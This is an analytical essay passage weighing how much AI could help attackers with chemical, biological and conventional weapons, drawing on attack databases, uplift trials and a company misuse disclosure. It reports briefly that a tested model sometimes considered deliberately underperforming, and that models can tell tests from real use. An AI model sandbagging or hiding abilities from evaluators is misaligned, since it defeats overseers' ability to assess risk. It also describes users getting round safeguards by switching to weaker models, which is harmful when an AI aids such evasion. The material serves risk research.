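Brobst's argument conflicts with the lone-wolf epidemic model as much as the case for chemical weapons does. He wants companies to consider an attack's probability as well as its size, and to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN weapons. He considers attackers ranging from one person with a chatbot to an insurgent army with captured tanks. No single combination of attacker and weapon represents all of these threats, and a laboratory trial that tests whether novices can make a virus would reveal almost nothing about what Boko Haram's AI units can do.

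Brobst would still focus the extra attention on explosives, which Hersman and Nelson treat as only one of several neglected threats. He thinks AI companies already take CBRN weapons seriously and points out that bombs have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Someone who believes only that AI changes little for mass-casualty weapons need not agree with either proposal, and could instead lower Righetti's estimate and conclude that the total risk is small.

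Juelich's interviews also suggest that the conventional danger could become an unconventional one. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has so far been conventional. To build such weapons, Boko Haram would still need materials and people able to work with them. But a unit that already asks chatbots about bombs could start asking about chemicals without new laptops, accounts or training.

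## How many people non-contagious weapons could kill

If a group like Boko Haram switched from bombs to chemicals, the danger would depend on how many people it could kill with them. Righetti argues for putting epidemics first on the assumption that non-contagious weapons almost never kill thousands. We can check this assumption against decades of records, but they are patchy, and we have only models for the largest possible attacks.

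### Supply and spread

For a non-contagious weapon, the death toll is a simple product:

deaths = people exposed × share of them who die

Reaching twice as many people takes at least twice as much of the agent, and usually more, because some of the extra is wasted on empty ground or on people who have already had a fatal dose.

Suppose an attacker who could kill 100 people with a chemical agent wants to kill 10,000. They would need roughly a hundred times as much of the agent, which means more materials, more work and more time to get caught. A contagious disease spreads without further work by the attacker. If each patient infects two others, the number of new cases grows 128-fold in seven rounds of infection. If each infects 1.5 others, it takes twelve rounds to grow more than a hundredfold.

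But contagious diseases don't always spread. Japan's army attacked at least 11 Chinese cities with plague around the time of the Second World War. The attacks killed an estimated 700 civilians and had little military effect, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). Some later estimates of the deaths are far higher. Plague also caused thousands of unintended casualties among Japanese troops.

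### The record of terrorist attacks

The Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of attacks by non-state groups, contains 390 CBRN attacks between 1970 and 2018. They killed 930 people, 921 of them in the 347 chemical attacks, according to *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*. The other attacks killed nine people, which matches Righetti's figure for biological terrorism. Chemical attacks killed fewer than three people each on average, and about 19 people a year worldwide.

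A more specialised source is the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* from START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. POICN covers 517 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2016, including plots and failed attempts as well as attacks. Binder and Ackerman (2021) explain in *Pick Your POICN* that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism had relied on theory or a few famous cases. According to START, most earlier datasets also treated all their sources as equally reliable.

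Because POICN includes failed plots, researchers can use it to estimate how often a plot leads to serious harm. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to set a benchmark for AI tests. They counted 387 chemical plots in which somebody apparently intended to release an agent. Of these, 214 led to use and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use, four caused at least ten casualties, and none caused 100. Casualties include the injured, so the 11 chemical attacks did not necessarily kill 100 people each.

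START has since updated the data. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events up to mid-2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. They killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. So at most five attacks with known death tolls could have killed 100 or more people each in 35 years, and the true number is probably lower.

The two databases cover different years and use different rules for what counts, which probably explains much of the gap between 546 deaths and 930. The gap between their injury totals, 5,845 and 14,167, is harder to explain. Zanders's figure for the Tokyo subway attack alone is more than 5,500, which would leave very few injuries for the other 283 attacks in START's data, so START presumably counts the injured in Tokyo more strictly.

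### What POICN and its successor miss

START's researchers use only public sources and don't interview investigators. They could not establish how many people died in 28 of the 284 attacks, so the total of 546 deaths is a minimum. Coverage also depends on what governments choose to publish. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years, and one group carried out 22 of them in 1998. POICN begins in 1990, so it leaves out the 1984 attack in which members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. It therefore lists no biological attacks with at least 100 casualties.

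The main databases also leave out attacks by governments and most ordinary crime. START now keeps a separate list of criminal cases, which is still small. Its 71 events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. START's database of individual attackers, which goes back to 1932, includes 12 people who each killed five or more with CBRN agents. Together they killed 203 people, and the average of 17 each is higher than the death toll of the Tokyo subway attack. All 12 had criminal motives, and Binder knows of only one with an advanced education.

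These cases, none of which involved AI, weaken the assumption that a lone attacker needs expertise to kill with an unconventional weapon. But they also suggest that lone attackers without expertise usually kill tens of people at most.

### The record of state attacks

Governments have killed many more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people by most estimates. Even the lower figure is more than three times the death toll of all chemical terrorist attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database.

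The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026) documented 222 chemical attacks in Syria between December 2012 and December 2024. Assad's government carried out 217 of them, killing 1,514 people. That is about 126 people a year, nearly seven times as many as chemical terrorists killed per year worldwide. Islamic State carried out the other five attacks, which injured 132 people.

Most of the people killed by chemical weapons in Syria died in a single attack, on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Death counts for that attack differ by a factor of five. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others’*, French intelligence confirmed at least 281 deaths from videos, and British intelligence believed at least 350 people had died. The U.S. government's preliminary assessment was 1,429 deaths. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2025) recorded 1,144. Hadawe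 (2026) reported in *Ghouta chemical attack*, written for Syria's state news agency, that a survivors' association had documented 1,466.

The French and British figures are minimums, and French models were consistent with as many as 1,500 deaths, so the true toll was probably above 1,000. Using the American figure for Ghouta would raise the Syrian Network's total for the whole war to about 1,800.

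Official inquiries do not establish the total number of deaths, because they investigate one incident at a time. OPCW's *Reasonable grounds to identify Syrian Arab Air Forces as perpetrators* (2023) concludes that a 2018 attack on Douma killed 43 named people. The investigators' fifth report, OPCW (2026), covers only a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, nearly ten years after it happened.

### The anthrax estimate

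No recorded chemical attack or anthrax release has killed as many people as an average epidemic. The accidental anthrax release at Sverdlovsk killed 66 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. That is more than seven times as many as biological terrorism killed from 1970 to 2019, but far fewer than the 130,000 to 3 million deaths the Office of Technology Assessment estimated for a very large anthrax attack on Washington, DC.

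The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the weather and on how many people live in the affected area. The estimate assumes an efficient attack on people without protection, and it counts everyone who receives a fatal dose as dead, although prompt antibiotics would save some of them. Even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 13,000 deaths, several times the toll at Halabja.

For a nerve agent, the same comparison gives between 300 and 8,000 deaths. The lowest anthrax figure is 16 times the highest chemical one, so grouping the two as non-contagious weapons hides a large difference in scale. Chemical attacks could be larger if a state carried them out. The Office of Technology Assessment also reproduces an estimate that a chemical attack by an air force could kill about 125,000 unprotected people in a densely populated city under optimum conditions. Iraq and Syria both had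 air forces, but neither killed nearly that many people with chemical weapons.

Righetti thinks such an attack would take a group with at least moderate resources, because it might require industrial-scale production and then further difficult steps to turn the product into a weapon. The 2001 anthrax letters contained only a tiny fraction of the amount the estimate assumes. The estimate therefore does little to undermine Righetti's focus on epidemics when considering lone attackers, but it is a good reason to analyse funded groups separately.

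### How often smaller attacks would have to happen

In Righetti's comparison, ten attacks a year that each killed 100 people would cause 1,000 deaths. Adding half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 would add 1,500 expected deaths a year, as many as fifteen of those attacks. The two risks would feel different, because fifteen attacks a year would dominate the news, while an epidemic with a yearly chance of 0.5% has a 61% chance of not happening in a century. Righetti's main model assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so the same half a point would add 12,500 expected deaths a year, equal to 125 attacks.

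The result depends on the figure of 100 deaths per attack, so the table shows how often attacks or epidemics of different sizes would have to happen to cause 1,000 expected deaths a year.

| Deaths each time | Example | Frequency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Average chemical terrorist attack, 1970–2018 | About 380 a year |
| 13 | Tokyo subway, 1995 | 77 a year |
| 100 | Righetti's example | 10 a year |
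| 1,144 | Ghouta, by the Syrian Network's count | One every 14 months |
| 8,000 | Highest nerve agent estimate | One every 8 years |
| 130,000 | Lowest anthrax estimate | One every 130 years |
| 300,000 | Average past epidemic | One every 300 years |
| 3 million | Highest anthrax estimate | One every 3,000 years |

The comparison strongly supports Righetti on chemical terrorism. Chemical terrorism has killed about 19 people a year, so AI would have to make it more than fifty times as deadly to reach 1,000 deaths a year. Some of the people who died would have died anyway, because attackers can switch weapons. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves had abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack.

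Righetti expects society to respond with stronger defences. That is plausible for terrorism in a country at peace, but it did not happen in Syria, where the government was the attacker. Assad's forces carried out about 18 chemical attacks a year for twelve years, compared with ten a year in Righetti's example. They killed far fewer than 1,000 people a year because the average attack killed seven. For a government at war with part of its own population, the limit was the number of deaths per attack, which AI could conceivably increase.

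The death tolls alone don't show whether anthrax or epidemics matter more. Adding half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a large anthrax attack would add between 650 and 15,000 expected deaths, compared with 1,500 for the average epidemic. Which matters more depends on how much AI would raise the probability of each.

### What a death count misses

Chemical weapons injure many more people than they kill. The Syrian government's attacks injured 11,080 people, about seven for every death, and the Tokyo attack injured more than 400 for every death. *Syria's Chemical Weapons and the Hidden Health Crisis* (Mohammed, 2025) describes survivors with severe respiratory illness and permanent lung damage more than a decade after the first attacks in Syria.

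Fear is harder to measure than casualties. Chemical weapons caused less than 5% of the more than one million casualties in the Iran–Iraq war, but the military analyst Anthony Cordesman, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, thought they had a critical effect on Iranian morale by late 1987. The office itself found no clear proof that they had affected civilian morale. An anthrax attack could also cost the economy up to $26 billion for every 100,000 people affected, according to the Heritage Foundation.

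Attacks can also bring other countries into a conflict. After Ghouta, the US administration asked Congress to authorise a military strike on Syria. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government sites a week after the attack on Douma, which had killed 43 people. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that Saddam Hussein, when he fired missiles at Israel in 1991, had to consider that Israel might answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. If an attack that killed 50 people had even a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 100,000, the war would add 1,000 expected deaths, twenty times the direct toll. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real probability.)

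Epidemics also cause lasting illness, fear and economic damage, as COVID-19 did on an enormous scale, so counting these harms does not automatically strengthen the case for worrying about chemical weapons. It does so mainly where the harm is out of proportion to the deaths. Escalation is the clearest example, because governments may respond to the use of a banned weapon as much as to the number of people it killed.

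### Whether the past can limit the future

The 390 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database's CBRN record killed 930 people in total over 49 years, so no single attack killed 1,000. But by the usual statistical standard, the record is still compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 6% for an attack that large, because at 6% there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 49 years. If such an attack killed 10,000 people, a 6% yearly chance would mean 600 expected deaths a year, about thirty times the average in the record.

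The same reasoning applies to deliberate epidemics, which terrorists have also never caused. If one had a 6% chance of happening each year and would kill 300,000 people, the expected toll would be 18,000 deaths a year. The historical record can't rule out either figure, so any ranking of the two dangers has to rest on arguments about how the weapons work and who could make them. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past reveals little about how accurate the forecasts are.

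The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, but it has changed. Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. One new group interested in these weapons could reverse the decline. Apart from the Chinese cases of 1998, each of the three big surges in attacks came from a single organisation: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017.

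At least 43% of the attacks in START's data happened during an active insurgency. Binder warns that insurgents often have more resources and a safer place to work than terrorists do, and that their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years.

An attacker's supplies indicate the possible death toll better than the number of past attacks does. AI can give a lone attacker better advice, but the attacker still has only as much poison as one person can make or obtain, so even with excellent help, a lone attacker is unlikely to kill many thousands with chemicals. An insurgent army or a government can increase its supply, so the largest past attack is only a minimum estimate of what it could do. The higher estimates come from models more than thirty years old.

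## What trials and incidents show about who gains from AI

How dangerous these weapons become also depends on whom AI helps. Righetti puts novices first, Moulange thinks people with some expertise gain more, and the Boko Haram interviews point to organised groups. Evidence on this disagreement comes from experiments in which only some participants get an AI model, and from one AI company's description of what scientists tried to do with its products.

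### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually assign similar people at random to work either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Without random assignment, more skilled or motivated people might end up in the AI group and make the model look more useful than it is. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so participants work on a proxy task that requires similar skills but is harmless or done only on paper. Judges then score the work, ideally without knowing who had AI. The difference between the two groups' scores is the estimated uplift on that task.

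That estimate may not apply to a real attack. Volunteers in a laboratory trial may get further than an attacker would, because they are given premises and materials that an attacker would have to find, and they don't have to hide from the police. But they stop when the trial ends, whereas an attacker could practise for a year. A trial also usually covers only some stages of an attack.

The comparison group is also becoming less like ordinary internet users, who now see AI-written summaries in their search results. The organisers of the two largest recent trials had to keep these summaries from participants who were supposed to work without AI.

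### Early trials on paper

One of the first trials, now mainly of historical interest, was a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published in January 2024. In it, 36 people with varying levels of expertise planned hypothetical biological attacks. Plans scored slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study partly measured the models' safeguards.

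A trial that OpenAI published the same month tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The gains weren't statistically significant, so this is only a hint that experts benefit more.

Such trials were still rare in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one unusually able person can noticeably change the average.

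### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 156 hours over eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Righetti was one of the two senior authors.

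One group of 77 people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so.

So few people succeeded that this result is hard to interpret. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 12% and 27%. Both overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

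Other measures were more favourable to AI. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, using an analysis of all the tasks combined that they designed after seeing the results.

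Even a 2.6-fold rise is far below the elevenfold rise in Righetti's main AI scenario. The comparison is loose because that scenario assumes a longer trial with a different virus, but mid-2025 models do not seem to have come close to producing a rise that large.

The participants' habits suggest why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. On the task that required the most analysis, the models often gave wrong answers. People with AI ordered their materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. The popularity of videos suggests that some practical skills are hard to learn from text. However, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Brent and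 McKelvey in their dispute with critics about tacit knowledge.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question, whereas experts can. If so, a trial with novices underestimates how much AI helps trained people. The trial couldn't test this because no participant had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Among these participants, prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with growing cells.

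### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. (This is not the Zhang who devised the attacker profiles.) Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

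Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it (range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets the experts had answered, though the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

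The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, perhaps because the novices overruled good answers or asked poor questions. On this kind of task, someone who simply copied the model's answer would often have done better, whatever their training. Novices therefore show large gains on these tests, because they start with so little and the model can do nearly all the work.

The measured gain was much smaller in the laboratory, where somebody still has to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and laboratory work. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A microbiologist who has never worked on viruses, for instance, already has many of the practical skills that Hong's novices had to learn.

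Both trials used models from 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that in-depth studies often don't fit companies' release schedules. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Anthropic judges that its newer model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement doesn't come from a new laboratory trial of novices, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds in late 2026.

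### Why experts are the missing group

By mid-2026, researchers had published several trials of novices and a few in which experts did written exercises, but apparently none that measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory. This gap is serious because people who are already close to making a weapon need the least extra help. If AI makes experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, trials of novices will reveal the danger too late.

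Experts are also harder to study than novices. Researchers can recruit 150 people who have never worked in a laboratory and expect to divide them into two similar groups, but two virologists with doctorates may have quite different skills. Experts are expensive to hire for eight weeks, and a task hard enough to challenge them may be uncomfortably close to real weapons work.

Companies have begun to fill the gap, but so far their tests cover only planning and analysis. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, biologists with doctorates earned about 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would have made them fail.

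In one test of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic described in June 2026, ten chemists with doctorates worked separately on a problem about new chemical weapons, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and most rated its help as moderate. In another test, each of five teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages of a biological attack, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

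A third exercise had a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI specialist. Three were experts in plant disease, including two of the world's leading specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all the teams with a plant disease expert. The teams had 16 hours to do work that the judges estimated would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

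Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only six teams. If all six had been equally good, two generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five by luck. Still, world-leading specialists would normally expect to beat generalists easily in their own field, so their failure to do so is informative. It is also the best evidence so far that AI can help people trained in a neighbouring subject make up for their lack of specialist training.

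Anthropic also observed that its chemists with more expertise got more out of the model. That alone does not prove that experts gain most, because a novice may gain more from a mediocre answer they could never have found than an expert does from an excellent one they could have worked out alone. Measuring uplift at each level of expertise would require a control group without AI at each level. The five biological teams had no such control group, and three chemists are too few to give a reliable baseline.

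Trained users also have an advantage because they are more likely to notice the model's faults. The model made arithmetic errors, gave different estimates of the same quantity, and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones.

Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class specialists, though it might do so in a few areas. The company thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. This assessment supports the view that organised teams have a lot to gain from AI, but it is based on small exercises, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

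Tests of this kind also depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic removed the safeguards for the trials, but the model still sometimes considered refusing dangerous tasks or deliberately doing them poorly. The company thinks this made no significant difference. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities.

### What the estimates for each type of attacker imply

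The table starts from the twelve experts' 2024 estimates, cited by Righetti, of each attacker's chance of making a dangerous virus. Its assumption that AI triples everyone's odds is again only illustrative.

| | Experts' estimate | If AI tripled the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0–5% | 0–14% | 0–9 |
| Highly skilled individuals | 55–75% | 79–90% | 15–24 |
| Somewhat capable groups | 40–50% | 67–75% | 25–27 |

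Groups gain most here because they start near the middle of Wiblin's S-shaped curve. A novice at the top of the range would need AI to multiply their odds by about eight to gain as much as a group does. That could happen, since novices have the most to learn. In Righetti's main scenario, AI multiplies science graduates' odds by about twelve, but they gain only 10 percentage points because they start at 1%.

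If the 2024 estimates are roughly right, AI probably adds more to each attempt by a group or a skilled individual than to each attempt by a novice. This is compatible with Righetti's argument for prioritizing novices, which is based mostly on their number.

These estimates are uncertain, though. The experts gave groups a lower chance than skilled individuals, which is odd because a group could presumably hire such individuals. They may have been thinking of organisational problems like those at Aum Shinrikyo, or twelve experts may be too few for a precise estimate. The figures also cover only making a virus, and an easier or harder weapon would change who gains most.

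### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to, but not who is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, offers some evidence about that. It covers many kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

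| Subject | Link to a state | What the researchers used Claude for | Did the safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Help with a grant application, and later with editing research documents | They blocked the application, but not the later editing |
| Bird flu in mammals | None described | Study planning, data analysis and writing | Only on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
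| The virus family that includes smallpox | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | No |
| Animal venoms | State-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins, and software to design related molecules | Largely not |
| Toxins and a viral protein | National research programme | Redesigning molecules on a computer, and progress reports | Largely not |

Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) simplify what happened. In several cases Claude did much of what the researchers asked. Anthropic later banned the accounts it found, but the people behind the chikungunya case returned within days.

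Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It said those involved were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. All of the research could have had a legitimate purpose. The study of the smallpox family, for example, looked at ways to weaken a virus, and the venom project was officially a search for painkillers and other medicines.

The suspicion comes from the subject of the research combined with its setting. A military institute was to carry out the chikungunya project, which aimed to make a virus more harmful. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Several users also concealed who or where they were. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so even a vaccine scientist would have to hide their location to use it.

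Outside reviewers drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly seeking such help. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The published evidence supports Klein's view, since it establishes that state-linked scientists wanted American AI for sensitive research but not that any of them were building a weapon.

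The cases also don't show how much AI helped. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher received limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. A laboratory that uses AI to produce a grant application in an hour saves time, but it still has to do the experiments, and it may well have been able to write the application without AI.

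The five cases also do not show that experts misuse AI more than novices do. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Models may refuse a novice who openly asks for a weapon, and such a case would not be notable enough to publish. When the company searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have found a lone attacker, because it covered only activity connected with those institutions.

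The disclosure does weaken the assumption that capable organisations have no use for commercial chatbots. The scientists had laboratories and colleagues but still went to some trouble to use Claude. The same report describes organised users working on conventional weapons. Volz counts three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context points to the Houthi militia. Juelich (2026) likewise warns in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram is only the start.

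### Predictions that events could test

If nobody can run the decisive experiment, researchers can instead make predictions and wait. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, co-written by Juelich and published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen, and events could prove these wrong, unlike most warnings about AI.

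The views about who gains most from AI also imply different patterns of attacks. If novices gain most, investigators should eventually find attackers with no relevant training who completed the technical work with a model's help. If people with some expertise gain most, the first serious cases should involve attackers like a chemist working outside their speciality or a group with a few scientists. If AI mainly improves familiar methods, more bombings and shootings should succeed while chemical and biological attacks stay rare.

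A single attack would settle little. Suppose one view implies that groups will carry out 70% of AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks, and a rival view implies 30%. Someone who began undecided and then saw one attack by a group should give the first view a 70% chance of being right. After three such attacks in a row, that would rise to about 93%. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the attacks as independent.)

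Investigators would also have to establish that AI made a difference. The Las Vegas and Delhi cases show how hard that is. The most useful evidence would be a record of what the attacker tried before using AI, where they got stuck, and whether the model got them past that point.

Even a clear case would be better evidence of which attacks come first than of which will kill the most people. The first attack to involve AI will probably be fairly small whichever view is right, because smaller attacks are easier and more frequent.

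## Whether tests on viruses can stand in for tests on chemical weapons

Most of the trials described so far involved biology, as do most of the tests that AI companies publish. But companies often treat chemical and biological weapons as a single risk, so a virology test result can determine which safeguards a model gets against both. Hersman and Nelson want separate chemical tests instead. These would require money and time from scarce experts, so it matters how well virology tests work as a proxy for chemical ones.

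### What a good proxy needs

Tests on viruses can stand in for tests on chemical weapons only if a model's abilities in the two subjects rise together, so that a high score in virology indicates high ability in chemistry. The safeguards that follow a worrying result must also cover both subjects. If a company responds to an alarming virology score by blocking only questions about viruses, it has done nothing about chemical weapons, even if the scores are closely related.

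Even abilities that rise together can reach a dangerous level at different times. Suppose each new model gains 10 points in both subjects, a score of 60 is dangerous in either, and chemistry is always 20 points ahead. The scores are perfectly correlated, but chemistry becomes dangerous two models before virology does. The company could solve this by setting its virology alarm at 40, but it would have to test chemistry at least occasionally to know how far ahead it is.

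An alarming result on a virology test can be a good reason to add chemical safeguards, but a reassuring result is a poor reason to leave them out. If the result is alarming and the company adds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, it makes chemical misuse harder whether or not the model was good at chemistry. If the result is reassuring, the company may release a model that is already dangerous in chemistry.

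### General ability and shared filters

The main argument for using virus tests as a proxy is that different sciences draw on many of the same abilities. A model has to find and combine relevant papers, do calculations, plan a long project and explain why an experiment failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model led on most of the company's life science benchmarks, including ones in bioinformatics, protein design and organic chemistry. We would expect that pattern if the benchmarks all depended on one general ability. But a model can lead in two subjects and still be much closer to a dangerous level in one of them.

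Some evidence also suggests that biological and chemical safeguards overlap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too much harmless work. It still barred toxicology and virology, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Toxicology is the study of poisons, so a filter built for biology already stops some of the questions a chemical attacker might ask.

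That doesn't show that the filter covers chemistry as well as it covers viruses. Toxicology is about what a poison does to the body, not how to make it, and questions about making it can look like ordinary industrial chemistry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still calls the filters "biology safeguards", but the name alone isn't enough to tell what they block.

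### Different skills and different warning signs

*Mind the Chemical Gap* criticises the use of biological tests as a proxy for chemical ones because chemical and biological programmes differ in their ingredients, their supply chains and the traces they leave in public records. A single warning threshold based on biological results could therefore miss a rise in chemical ability. The essay attributes this criticism partly to the OPCW, but the commentary it cites appeared four months before the OPCW's report.

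For testing a model, the differences in materials between viruses and chemical weapons matter less than the differences in skill, because no chatbot supplies materials. The differences in materials matter more for safeguards than for testing, because a company has to know what the early stages of a chemical plot look like to recognise one, and experience with virology helps little with that.

Safeguards in different areas do not always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The newer model did better in long conversations about biological weapons, but slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal substances. Someone who had seen only the biological result would not have expected that decline. This is only a hint about chemical weapons, though, because illegal substances are a different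 category and the two tests used different formats.

The essay also objects that no chemical benchmark tests whether AI can help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme, for instance by searching customs records or satellite images. Such a test would be useful to the OPCW, which hopes to use AI in its work, but it would measure how much a model helps defenders, not how dangerous the model is.

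### What the public chemical benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets testers compare models. The best-known one with a chemical weapons component is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has separate parts on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the chemistry part consists of 408 multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Chemical Gap* lists three other benchmarks:

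- ChemBench, which tests reasoning about chemistry
- ChemSafetyBench, with more than 30,000 items on the properties, legality and production of chemicals
- SOSBench, with 3,000 prompts from six sciences, one of which is chemistry

Some of these tests measure a model's knowledge, and others measure whether it refuses to answer. A model that refuses every question may still be able to answer them correctly, and would then become dangerous as soon as somebody got past its safeguards. A score that counts refusals as wrong answers would hide this risk.

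Multiple-choice knowledge is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. The model only has to pick the right answer from a list, whereas an attacker would have to work out which question to ask. Guessing also inflates scores. Experts scored 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry part, according to the essay. With four options per question, someone who knew only 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score. A model can therefore match the experts on this test without knowing very much, let alone being able to guide a beginner through practical work.

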